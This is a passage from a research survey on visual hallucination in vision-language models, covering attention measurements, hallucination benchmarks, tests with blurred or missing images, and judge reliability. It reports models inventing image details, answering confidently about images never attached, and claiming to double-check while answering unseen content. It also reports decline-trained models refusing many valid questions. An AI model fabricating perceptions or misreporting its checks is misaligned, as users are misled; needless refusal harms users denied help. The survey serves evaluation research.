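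Attention weights alone can't show whether a model still needs the image, so the researchers also removed it. After 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens, they deleted the stored vectors of all the visual tokens and let the model continue from the text. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent:

| Benchmark | Image kept | Deleted after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
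| WeMath | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| LogicVista | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| MMStar | 68.0 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| HallusionBench | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 |

On LogicVista, a set of visual logic problems, deleting the image after 50 tokens lowered the score by 16.5 points, even though visual attention is typically near or past its peak by then. Deleting it after 100 tokens still lowered the score by 8 points. Evidently, a model can still get information it needs from the image while giving it a small and shrinking share of attention.

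The small losses in the last two columns are weak evidence that late deletion does little harm, because the prompts asked for brief reasoning and many answers had ended before the researchers deleted anything. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote 109 tokens on average. On LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B often continued past token 300 and lost 4.0 points even with the latest deletion. Qwen3-VL-2B also wrote many long answers on LogicVista and lost only 0.2 points, but it answered just 33.7 percent correctly without any deletion. We can't infer much from these results about reasoning chains of several thousand tokens.

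Deleting the visual tokens also doesn't remove all the information the model has taken from the image. The question and the first reasoning steps come after the image in the sequence, so their vectors can already contain visual information, and they remain available after the deletion. A model that attends to the word "Tuesday" in its own text may be getting some information about Tuesday's bar that way, but $V_t$ counts this as attention to text.

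The researchers got similar results when they removed the visual tokens from the upper layers for the whole response. Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, scored 73.1 percent on WeMath without visual tokens in the last 5 layers, slightly more than with the full image, and 52.1 percent without them in the last 15. Removing visual tokens can also make answers longer. On HallusionBench, removing them from the last 15 layers of Qwen3-VL-4B lengthened its average answer from 109 to 268 tokens and lowered its score from 74.6 to 68.0 percent.

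### Fewer remarks about checking the image

A similar decline appears in what models write. Jin and colleagues divided each reasoning chain into ten parts of equal length and had GPT-4.1 mark visual and verbal reflection in each part. In visual reflection, a model questions what it has seen, such as by writing that it should double-check the image. In verbal reflection, it questions its argument, such as by writing that an earlier assumption might be wrong.

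Reasoning-trained models such as QVQ-72B-Preview produced more verbal and visual reflection than instruction-tuned ones such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Verbal reflection increased until about the middle of the reasoning chain and then decreased, whereas visual reflection decreased throughout. Jin and colleagues call this pattern "Look Light, Think Heavy". They also found that the attention of Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning-trained model, increasingly shifted from the image to its own reasoning.

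Good reasoning might show the same pattern, because it makes sense to check a reading of the image before using it and to check an argument after making it. Jin and colleagues therefore hid key information in the images with mosaics, so that the right response was to decline to answer. Both kinds of reflection increased, which suggests that the models' remarks depend at least partly on what the image shows. But the models still rarely declined. Because they could write that something was hard to see and then answer as if they had seen it, counting such remarks is a poor way to measure how much their reasoning relies on the image.

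### Bringing the image back

If low visual attention causes errors, raising it partway through the reasoning chain should help. Tian and colleagues, who attribute late misreadings to "visual forgetting", tested two ways to raise it. In visual replay, they inserted a smaller copy of the image at four roughly evenly spaced points in the chain, always at a comma, full stop or line break. With the focus prompt, they added a sentence such as "I have to look back" to the model's own text at similar points. In the example they plotted, visual attention rose sharply right after both kinds of insertion.

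Average accuracy over ten benchmarks also rose slightly. Vision-R1-7B went from 53.4 percent to 54.0 with the focus prompt and 54.7 with visual replay. VLAA-Thinker-7B, another reasoning-trained model, went from 51.7 percent to 52.3 with the prompt and 53.2 with replay. Replay improved both models on all ten benchmarks, by 0.5 to 3.2 points.

This consistency is the best evidence that the decline does some harm. But Tian and colleagues took many of the scores without insertions from the models' original papers, so small differences in test setup could account for part of the gains. They also didn't try inserting an irrelevant picture or a neutral sentence. "I have to look back" might help simply because it prompts the model to recheck its work.

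Replay could also help even if the model has forgotten nothing. The original image usually comes before the question, so the language model can't use the question when it processes the image's tokens. The copy comes after the question and part of the reasoning, so the model can use both when it processes the copy.

Tian and colleagues found that adding a reward for high visual attention during training barely improved a model's accuracy. The model averaged 51.8 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 51.6 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewarding the model for correctly judging statements about the image worked much better, which suggests that the information a model extracts matters more than how much attention it gives the image.

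Those statements also provide a more direct test of forgetting. GPT-5 wrote simple true and false statements about each image without seeing the question, such as that a bus stands on a flatbed trailer. Tian and colleagues cut off Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning chains at different points and asked the model whether a statement was true. Its accuracy fell along the chain to close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. After the model was trained on such statements, its accuracy stayed at about 90 percent throughout.

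The first result shows that a long reasoning chain can make a model worse at reporting what is in the image, at least when an unrelated claim interrupts the chain. The second shows that the visual information is still accessible late in the chain. The untrained model therefore fails because it uses the visual tokens poorly or handles the interruption poorly, not because the tokens are lost.

Their early-stopping test also limits how many failures late forgetting could explain. Of the failed chains, 4.5 percent gave the right answer when stopped at the 20 percent mark, and 8.8 percent did at the 60 percent mark. Taking all four stopping points together, the share was 15.4 percent, including lucky guesses. Forgetting could also keep a model from ever reaching the right answer, which this test doesn't detect.

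### Right and wrong answers

Visual attention fell in nearly all of the responses that Raghu and Pandev analysed, and about 80 percent of those responses were correct, so a decline alone does not indicate a wrong answer. Whether attention was lower in wrong responses than in correct ones depended on the benchmark.

On HallusionBench, visual attention averaged over the whole reasoning was 0.75 to 1.05 standard deviations lower for wrong answers than for correct ones, depending on the model. But a gap of 0.36 to 0.82 standard deviations was already there at the first token, before any decline. This initial gap may partly reflect the images themselves, since some images could both attract less attention and be harder to interpret. In the two Qwen models, the gap then widened during the reasoning, as expected if losing attention contributes to errors.

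On MathVista, models started out paying more attention to the image when their final answer was wrong than when it was right, by 0.34 to 0.41 standard deviations. In the Qwen models, this difference later reversed slightly, and no model showed a significant difference over the reasoning as a whole. Raghu and Pandev suggest that a model can read a diagram early and then work with symbols, so attending to the diagram less does no harm. Results on MMMU-Pro were in between, with a moderate gap for GLM-4.6V-Flash, a smaller one for Qwen3-VL-8B and no significant gap for Qwen3-VL-2B.

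### Flagging confident answers with little visual attention

Even if low attention doesn't cause errors, it might help to predict them. The usual warning sign is uncertainty, which Raghu and Pandev measured as entropy. At each token this is

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens, rescaled to add up to one. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 1 when two tokens are equally likely. Averaged over the full response, it was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

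Entropy can't show whether a confident answer came from the image or from the language prior. In one case, GLM-4.6V-Flash answered a question about a doctored map according to what such a map normally shows, and was wrong with 87.2 percent confidence. On a nearly identical question about the original map, it was right with 90.2 percent confidence. Its attention to the image declined much less in the second case, although the language prior alone would have given the right answer there.

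To summarise attention over the reasoning, Raghu and Pandev used the area under the line through the five measurements taken there:

$$V_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=0}^{3} \left( V_{p_i} + V_{p_{i+1}} \right).$$

For measurements of 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, this gives 0.18. They then modelled the probability of a right answer as

$$\log \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \beta_E E + \beta_V V + \beta_{EV} E V + \beta_L L,$$

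where $E$, $V$ and $L$ are entropy, $V_{\text{total}}$ and length, each in standard deviations from its average. The coefficient $\beta_{EV}$ shows whether low attention is especially bad in a confident answer. If entropy and attention are both one standard deviation below average, $EV$ is $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$, so a negative $\beta_{EV}$ lowers the odds of a right answer.

On MMMU-Pro, the coefficient was −0.41 for GLM-4.6V-Flash and −0.61 for Qwen3-VL-8B. If the rest of the formula predicted an 80 percent chance of a right answer, these coefficients would lower it to 73 and 68 percent, respectively. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals from −0.87 to −0.07 and from −1.36 to −0.14. On MathVista, the coefficients were close to zero or slightly positive.

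Raghu and Pandev turned this into a rule for rejecting answers. Given 1,000 answers, the rule accepts the 900 with the lowest entropy. It then rejects the 45 of these (5 percent) with the lowest $V_{\text{total}}$ and loosens the entropy threshold until it has accepted 900 again. In the best case, GLM-4.6V-Flash on MMMU-Pro, this lowered the error rate among accepted answers by 1.94 percentage points, or about 17 errors in 900. On MathVista, it raised the error rate by 1.2 to 1.9 points.

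They tested the rule in 18 combinations of a model, a benchmark for fitting the entropy predictor and a different benchmark for the test. It helped in 6 and did harm in 12. According to the paper, the sign of $\beta_{EV}$ perfectly predicts whether the rule helps. That seems to be wrong. The paper lists three pairs of model and test benchmark where the rule helped, and with two possible fitting benchmarks each, these would account for all six successes. Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU-Pro isn't among them, although its coefficient is the most negative of those given.

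The rule therefore helps only if a developer knows in advance that a task requires continued attention to the image, and even then the gain is small. Simply adding visual attention to an entropy-based error predictor improved its ranking of right and wrong answers in only 4 of the 18 combinations.

### The Prelim Attention Score

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measure attention to the model's own text instead of the image. They call the text written so far the "prelim", short for preliminary output. When the model mentions an object, the Prelim Attention Score is the share of attention that goes from that word to the prelim:

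$$s_{\text{prelim}}(k) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1} A^{(h)}(k, j).$$

Here $k$ is the position of the object word, $m$ is the number of input tokens, and $A^{(h)}(k,j)$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on position $j$ when processing the word. The sum covers everything the model has written before the object word and is averaged over the $H$ heads of the network's first layer. If the model puts 60 percent of its attention on earlier output when processing "bottle" and 40 percent when processing "cups", the bottle is more likely than the cups to be a hallucination.

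Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested the score on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, three older models with 7 billion parameters. The models described more than 10,000 photographs in detail, and a program compared the objects they mentioned with a list of those known to be present. A random hallucinated object had a higher score than a random real one 85.0 percent of the time. For the best competing method, which uses attention to the image, the figure was 80.3 percent. However, the competing method did better for MiniGPT-4 on one of the two photo collections, with 88.0 percent against 85.6.

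They attribute the result to the model slipping into a mode of continuing from its own text. A separate test supports this without using attention. They replaced the photograph with each of a fixed set of others and measured how much the model's raw score for the object word changed. Scores for hallucinated objects tended to depend less on the real photograph, and this difference distinguished them from real objects 82.2 percent of the time. The test requires running the model once for each replacement photograph, 80 of them in one collection, whereas the Prelim Attention Score uses attention weights that the model already computes.

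The case for attention to the prelim in particular is weaker. In the first layer, attention to the user's instruction reached 84.7 percent, compared with 84.8 for the prelim, and even attention to the marker at the start of the input reached 83.5 percent. These shares of attention add up to one, and they all shift as the text grows. If hallucinated objects tend to come later in a description, a simple count of the words written so far might account for much of this accuracy. The five competing methods don't include such a count.

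The paper covers only objects in open-ended descriptions, not wrong colours, misread values or answers to questions. In a chain of thought, many correct steps would also normally have a high score. For example, a model subtracting 20 from 45 should attend to the numbers it has already written. In the laboratory's news release, *Seeing Or Guessing?*, Clark (2026) suggests medical imaging and engineering diagrams as eventual uses, but the published tests used everyday photographs.

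## Testing for invented image content

Objects are only one of the things that a model can invent. The umbrella chart, with bars of 15, 45, 20 and 30 for Monday to Thursday, leaves room for at least five kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented object | "Friday's bar is the shortest." |
| Wrong attribute or count | "Tuesday's bar stands at 54." "The chart has six bars." |
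| Wrong relation | "Monday's bar is to the right of Tuesday's." |
| Invented event | "Sales fell on Wednesday because the shop closed early." |
| Too vague to check | "Sales were healthy around the middle of the week." |

The chart contradicts the first three kinds of statement, but it neither confirms nor rules out the early closing. For captions, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) similarly distinguishes objects that are wrong or absent from objects that nobody can verify from the image. The early closing still counts as a visual hallucination, because the image doesn't support it. In videos, a model can invent whole actions. Gemini models, for example, listed swaps for VET-Bench videos that contained none.

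If a test counts false statements, a model can improve its score by being vaguer. For example, the description "a bar chart about umbrellas" contains no error, but it doesn't help answer the question.

Most tests cover only part of this range. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) describes MME-Hall, a set of short questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects. *H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about attributes to POPE, an older test that covers only objects.

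### Counting objects in captions

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, checks the objects in a caption against a list of those in the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

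In one of the paper's examples, a system described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph had no bench. The bench is one of three objects in the caption, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33, and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ for this single caption is 1.

A program does the matching by turning plurals into singulars and using a list of synonyms to assign words to the 80 object types labelled in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It counts "player" as a person, for example, and doesn't count the "dog" in "hot dog" as a dog. It treats an object as present if either the labels or the captions that people wrote for the photograph include it. It uses both because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and people leave many objects out of their captions.

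The captioning systems of 2018 invented an object in 7.4 to 17.7 percent of their captions. Training a system to match human captions more closely could make this worse. For one system, such training raised the similarity score from 107.6 to 117.2 but also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4 to 13.6 percent. The systems that invented more tended to make the mistakes a text-only model would predict, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli.

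In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) applied CHAIR to five early VLMs and found that the scores depended heavily on the prompt. When they asked LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7 percent of its captions contained an invented object, compared with 62.7 percent when they asked for "a brief description". InstructBLIP had the best scores, below 4 percent with both prompts, but its captions averaged only about eight words.

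Longer captions give a model more chances to invent an object. If each mentioned object had a 5 percent chance of being invented, independently of the others, 14 percent of captions with three objects would contain an error, compared with 40 percent of captions with ten. But caption length doesn't fully explain LLaVA's result, because the share of its mentioned objects that were invented also rose, from 10.5 to 18.8 percent.

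Researchers still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens. Scores from that setting aren't comparable with those from 2023. CHAIR also doesn't check colours, positions or events, so it doesn't penalise a caption for calling a red bus blue.

### Asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a more stable alternative. It replaces the caption with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The standard version has 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

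There are three ways to choose the absent objects. The random version picks them at random, the popular version takes the most common objects in the collection, and the adversarial version takes those that most often appear with the objects in the photograph. The last two exploit the language prior and similar biases from training. In the captions that Li and colleagues examined, about half of the invented objects belonged to the ten most common types.

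Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 about present objects and 50 about absent ones. It says "yes" to 45 of the present objects and 15 of the absent ones. The usual scores are then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{45 + 35}{100} = 80\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{45}{45 + 15} = 75\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{45}{50} = 90\%,$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 0.75 \cdot 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 82\%.$$

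The main score, F1, combines precision and recall, so it reflects both invented and overlooked objects. The model in this example accepted 15 of 50 absent objects, but its F1 of 82 percent doesn't show this 30 percent error rate. A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 67 percent without using the image.

Of the 2023 models, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to practically every question, and LLaVA to at least 95 percent. InstructBLIP did best, but its F1 score fell from 89.3 percent with random objects to 78.5 percent with adversarial ones.

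Li and colleagues tested POPE's stability by asking LLaVA the questions in four different wordings. LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 percent, while its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ score varied from 10.5 to 18.8 percent across four caption prompts. This is weak evidence because a model that nearly always answers "yes" will have an F1 near 67 percent under any wording. A comparison with captions is more convincing, since MiniGPT-4's captions mentioned only 5 of the 1,445 objects for which it answered "no".

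POPE also inherits errors from the MSCOCO labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3 percent had the wrong answer and 13.8 percent were ambiguous. For example, a scooter was labeled "motorcycle", and it was unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Of the questions with the official answer "no", 1.7 percent had the wrong answer and 4.3 percent were ambiguous.

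Because of these errors, cautious models lost points for correctly denying that the scooter was a motorcycle. With the old labels, InternVL2.5-26B had the best F1 of 17 open models, at 90.1 percent averaged over the three versions, and it said "yes" more often than most. With the corrected labels, its average F1 rose to 91.3 percent but it dropped to tenth place, while Ovis2-4B rose from third place to first with 94.2 percent. Many of the models got more than 90 percent of both kinds of question right, so by April 2025 POPE could no longer separate them well.

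Correcting MSCOCO doesn't help tests built on other collections. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE alongside a similar test built on Pascal VOC, another collection of labelled photographs. In that test, three of every four questions are about objects not labelled in the image. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that missing labels are the main error in Pascal VOC, particularly for small objects. If a model correctly spots a small, unlabelled bottle, the test would therefore count the bottle as invented.

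### Setting the image against the language prior

POPE's adversarial questions make wrong guesses more likely, but its photographs are ordinary, so prior expectations usually match the image. *HallusionBench* (2023) separates the influence of expectations from that of the image with 455 control pairs, drawn from 346 figures and 1,129 questions. The figures include charts, maps, posters and famous optical illusions.

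In many pairs, the second image is an edited copy of the first. Suppose a chart of mountain heights shows Everest as the tallest bar, and the edited copy shows K2 as the tallest. For both images, the question is whether Everest is the tallest mountain according to the chart. A model that relies on what it has learned from text answers "yes" both times, so it gets one of the two questions right but fails the pair.

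*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such benchmarks, explains that HallusionBench also distinguishes two types of question. A model needs the image to answer vision-dependent questions, such as how two lines in an optical illusion compare. It might be able to answer vision-supplement questions, such as the mountain question, from its training data alone, and the image confirms or contradicts that answer.

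A model may fail a pair because its language prior outweighed the image, or because it missed the edit and answered from prior knowledge. Both produce the same answer, so a failed pair doesn't prove which one happened. The model is especially likely to miss an edit that changes only a digit or a thin line.

Models score lower on HallusionBench than on POPE. In an October 2026 evaluation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 56.2 percent of the HallusionBench questions correctly, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.8 percent in the experiments that deleted visual tokens, though the two studies may have graded answers differently.

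### Hiding the evidence

Models should sometimes decline to answer, but they rarely did in the mosaic test by Jin and colleagues. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) measured how often models decline in tests using charts from scientific papers. They tested eight models on their benchmark, SciFigBench, which has 250 figures.

In one test, the model was asked about a single blurred label that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart. When the label "Academic Funding" was blurred beyond recognition in one chart, GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart. In a second test, the context did reveal the hidden element, such as a blurred number between 20 and 40 on an axis, so a good model should work out the answer.

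The table shows results for five of the models, in percent. The last column gives the share of correct answers among those the models offered in the second test.

| Model | Admits the problem when asked | Mentions it in a description | Correct when context reveals the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 23 | 59 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15 | 13 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7 | 3 | 22 |
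| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5 | 2 | 15 |

When asked, only Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted the problem more than 19 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96 percent of cases and admitted the problem in 8 percent, so it must sometimes have done both. The two models described intact charts almost equally well, so how well a model describes charts doesn't show how it will respond when evidence is missing. The study didn't cover the successors to either model.

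GPT-5.2 mentioned the blur more often in free descriptions than in answers to direct questions. Oamen and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful pushes them to give a definite answer when asked for one. That is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without such training.

Models handled some types of misleading questions much better than others. Oamen and colleagues gave 1 point for rejecting a question's false assumption or declining to answer, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for answering as if the assumption were true. Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 0.94 on questions that required information missing from the chart, such as whether a difference was statistically significant, but 0.67 on questions about a nonexistent part of the chart, such as a benchmark line at 20. Phi-4 Multimodal averaged 0.56 and 0.04, respectively.

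### Leaving out the image

The most extreme version of the test provides no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions about images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching any images. On average, the models answered more than 60 percent of the questions without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing any uncertainty. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage.

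The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Telling models to base all statements on the visual evidence made mirages more common for nearly all of them. With instructions like this added, most models answered confidently 90 to 100 percent of the time. Models produced fewer mirages in the companies' chat interfaces than when accessed directly, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of that difference. The rates therefore depend on the prompt and interface as well as the model. Some of the prompts also misled the models by stating that an image was there.

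Blank and mismatched images test the same weakness. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence in 57.3 to 75.0 percent of cases. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models by asking each question with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. With the last three, the models answered as if the image supported the question in 45.0 to 88.2 percent of cases.

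Ahmed and colleagues trace this behaviour to training. If $A$ is the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image, the training loss of the best model that ignores the image exceeds that of the best model that uses it by exactly

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

The terms on the left are the uncertainty about the answer without the image and with it, and the right side is the information the image adds. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the text leaves both answers equally likely, ignoring the image raises the loss by 1 bit per question. If the text makes one answer 90 percent likely, ignoring the image raises the loss by only 0.47 bits, so training does less to make the model use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to handle them.

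An experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B supports the second part of this explanation. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the model further only on questions paired with the right images, its mirage rate on the other inputs rose from 44.7 to 96.4 percent. Adding blank images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response, eliminated mirages on blank images, but the rate for wrong images from the same field was still 91.6 percent.

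Their full method trains on all four kinds of input, after a first stage that teaches the model to tell the right image from wrong ones. The table shows the mirage rates of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent, averaged over four training runs:

| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong image, another field | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong image, same field | 37.5 | 24.4 |

The trained model still often accepted a wrong image from the right field, such as a different chest X-ray. It also refused more questions that it should have answered. With the right image, it refused 14.8 percent of questions on average, up from 2.6 percent, and 25.0 percent in one run. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9 percent, but the model refused 44.3 percent of questions with the right image. A model that refuses every question has a mirage rate of zero, so the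 rate means little without the share of unnecessary refusals.

Learning to decline raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on HallusionBench only from 56.2 to 56.7 percent. Noticing that an image is irrelevant is evidently a different skill from reading an unexpected detail in a relevant one.

### Right answers without looking

A mirage can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and found that without them the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. GPT-5.1 answered 76.0 percent of MMMU-Pro questions correctly with the images and 47.9 percent without them, which is 63 percent of its usual accuracy. Part of that is luck, because random guessing among four options would score 25 percent, or 33 percent of its usual accuracy.

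But luck doesn't explain all of it. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They suspect that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it could see the image. They also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading VLMs, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The comparison favours the small model because it was trained on questions from this benchmark, but the result shows that many of the answers can be inferred from the wording.

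Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, this removed 77 percent of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent. The 15.4 percent figure understates the model's visual ability. If three models guessed at random among five options, the procedure would still remove 49 percent of the questions, because at least one model would guess each of them correctly. The remaining questions are those where the wording misled all three models, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing.

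When the image is present, it's harder to tell whether the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, since a mirage can't be identified from the output alone. This comparison is still indirect, because a model could read an answer from the image that it would also have guessed without it.

### Checking each step of a chain

Final answers also say little about the accuracy of the reasoning behind them. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, therefore check every statement about the image in a chain of thought. A second VLM acts as the judge. It first writes its own description of the image, then splits the chain into steps and labels each one as perception or reasoning. A perception step makes a claim about the image, and the judge marks it as faithful or unfaithful. The result is the Unfaithful Perception Rate:

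$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{all perception steps}}.$$

In the chain "Tuesday's bar is at 45. Friday's bar is at 10. The fall is 35," the first two sentences are perception steps and the second is false, so the rate is 50 percent. The judge doesn't check the third sentence against the image because it is a reasoning step.

Uppaal and colleagues tested four reasoning-trained models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For one of them, ThinkLite-VL, 13.4 percent of perception steps were false on the perception questions of MMEvalPro, 22.0 percent on HallusionBench and 8.4 percent on MMVP, a set of questions about visual details. The share of chains with an error is higher. If errors were independent, at 13.4 percent per step, 35 percent of chains with three perception steps would contain at least one false statement.

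They also tested a repair, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet flags the first false step and the model rewrites it, with up to three attempts, before continuing. The table shows the results on MMVP in percent:

| Model | UPR | Right answers | UPR after repair | Right answers after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8 | 50.7 | 2.3 | 47.7 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4 | 35.0 | 1.7 | 39.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2 | 41.3 | 1.4 | 41.7 |
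| MM-Eureka | 6.9 | 30.7 | 3.1 | 37.3 |

Before the repair, the most accurate of the four models had the most false steps, and the least accurate had the fewest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that false descriptions and wrong answers don't always go together. The repair reduced false steps in every model, yet OpenVLThinker's accuracy fell. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced Claude as the detector for ThinkLite-VL, the rate of false steps fell almost as far, to 2.1 percent, but accuracy dropped from 35.0 to 32.0 percent.

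A model can give a right answer after a false description for several reasons. The false detail may not matter, as when the model gets the colour of Tuesday's bar wrong but its height right. Two errors may cancel out, or a wrong result may lead the model to pick the right option by luck. Uppaal and colleagues emphasise that the model may also reach its answer directly from its internal vectors and write the chain as a justification. The mirages are an extreme case, since they can combine a right answer with a description of an image that never existed.

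A reasoning chain can also leave out the one detail that matters. Omissions don't raise the rate of invented content, so a model could lower its rate by describing less, just as a short caption improves a CHAIR score.

### How far to trust a model as judge

Most of the newer tests use a model to grade the responses, and the grader's mistakes affect the results most when the tested model makes few errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 perception steps are false. A grader that catches 90 percent of the false steps and wrongly flags 5 percent of the true ones will flag 90 + 45 = 135 steps. The measured error rate is then 13.5 percent instead of 10, and a third of the flagged steps are true.

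Ahmed and colleagues compared their judges with human labels for 420 responses and found that the judges overcounted mirages. Their main judge, GPT-5.5, was given a caption of the image the model had received. It caught 96 percent of the mirages, but only 60 percent of the responses it flagged were mirages according to the human labels. For a judge that was given only the response text, that share fell to 48 percent. This judge also flagged answers that correctly described a wrong image. The true mirage rates are therefore probably lower than the published ones, although the five versions with human labels kept the same ranking.

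The two human annotators also disagreed more often about responses to wrong images from the same field (46 of 140) than about responses to blank images (13 of 140).

Asadi and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched images by sending none, but their judge, GPT-5, didn't check whether a response described anything visual. It counted every response as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a confident answer from general knowledge would also count.

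For *Journey Before Destination*, two of the paper's own authors labelled 300 chains. Their counts of the perception steps in each chain closely matched those of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with a correlation of 0.93. For the number of false steps, the correlation was 0.69 overall and only 0.56 on science questions. Asking the judge to explain its labels lowered the overall correlation slightly, to 0.65. Because the comparison uses counts, the judge and a person would count as agreeing if each found one false step, even in different sentences.

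Two judges from the same company may also make the same mistakes. When Uppaal and colleagues chose a detector for their repair, they treated Claude Sonnet 4's labels as the correct answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched those labels with an F1 of 97.8 percent on false steps. That figure and the correlation of 0.69 with people measure different things, but the contrast suggests that the two Claude models agree with each other more than either agrees with a human reader. Some of the improvement from the repair may therefore come from steps that Claude accepts but a person would not.

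## Whether longer reasoning adds hallucination

A longer reasoning chain gives a model more chances both to misdescribe the image and to detect a mistake. Counting false statements can't show which effect is stronger, because the count tends to grow with the text. Researchers therefore mostly check whether the model still answers questions about the image correctly.

Studies have compared reasoning-trained models with the models they were trained from, written reasoning chains with direct answers, and longer chains with shorter ones. Only the last comparison is strictly about length.

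### Reasoning-trained models and their base model

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning-trained models derived from Qwen2.5-VL with base models of the same size, either 3 or 7 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks that depend mainly on perception: MMVP, MMEvalPro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHAL. Every reasoning-trained model did worse than its base model. In one example, a reasoning-trained model counted three people in a picture of four.

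The training method also mattered. On four perception benchmarks, the base model scored highest, models trained only with reinforcement learning came next, and models first given supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning chains came last. Liu and colleagues suggest that imitating written chains teaches a rigid style of reasoning. In their example, OpenVLThinker, a fine-tuned model, writes a long chain and wrongly concludes that a shoe is already tied. Ocean-R1, trained only with reinforcement learning, writes a shorter chain and picks out the important detail.

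Because the drop appears at both sizes, the researchers attribute it to reasoning and not to model size. But the reasoning-trained models differ from the base model in their weights as well as in how much they write. Much of their extra training used mathematics problems, which may have made them somewhat worse at interpreting photographs. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on existing models and did no controlled retraining.

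### Changing the length of the chain

To study length more directly, Liu and colleagues lengthened or shortened the reasoning chains of five reasoning-trained models in three ways. One was to cap the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens, called a token budget. Another was to let the model reason under a limit of 4,096 tokens, stop it partway, add the word "Wait" and let it continue.

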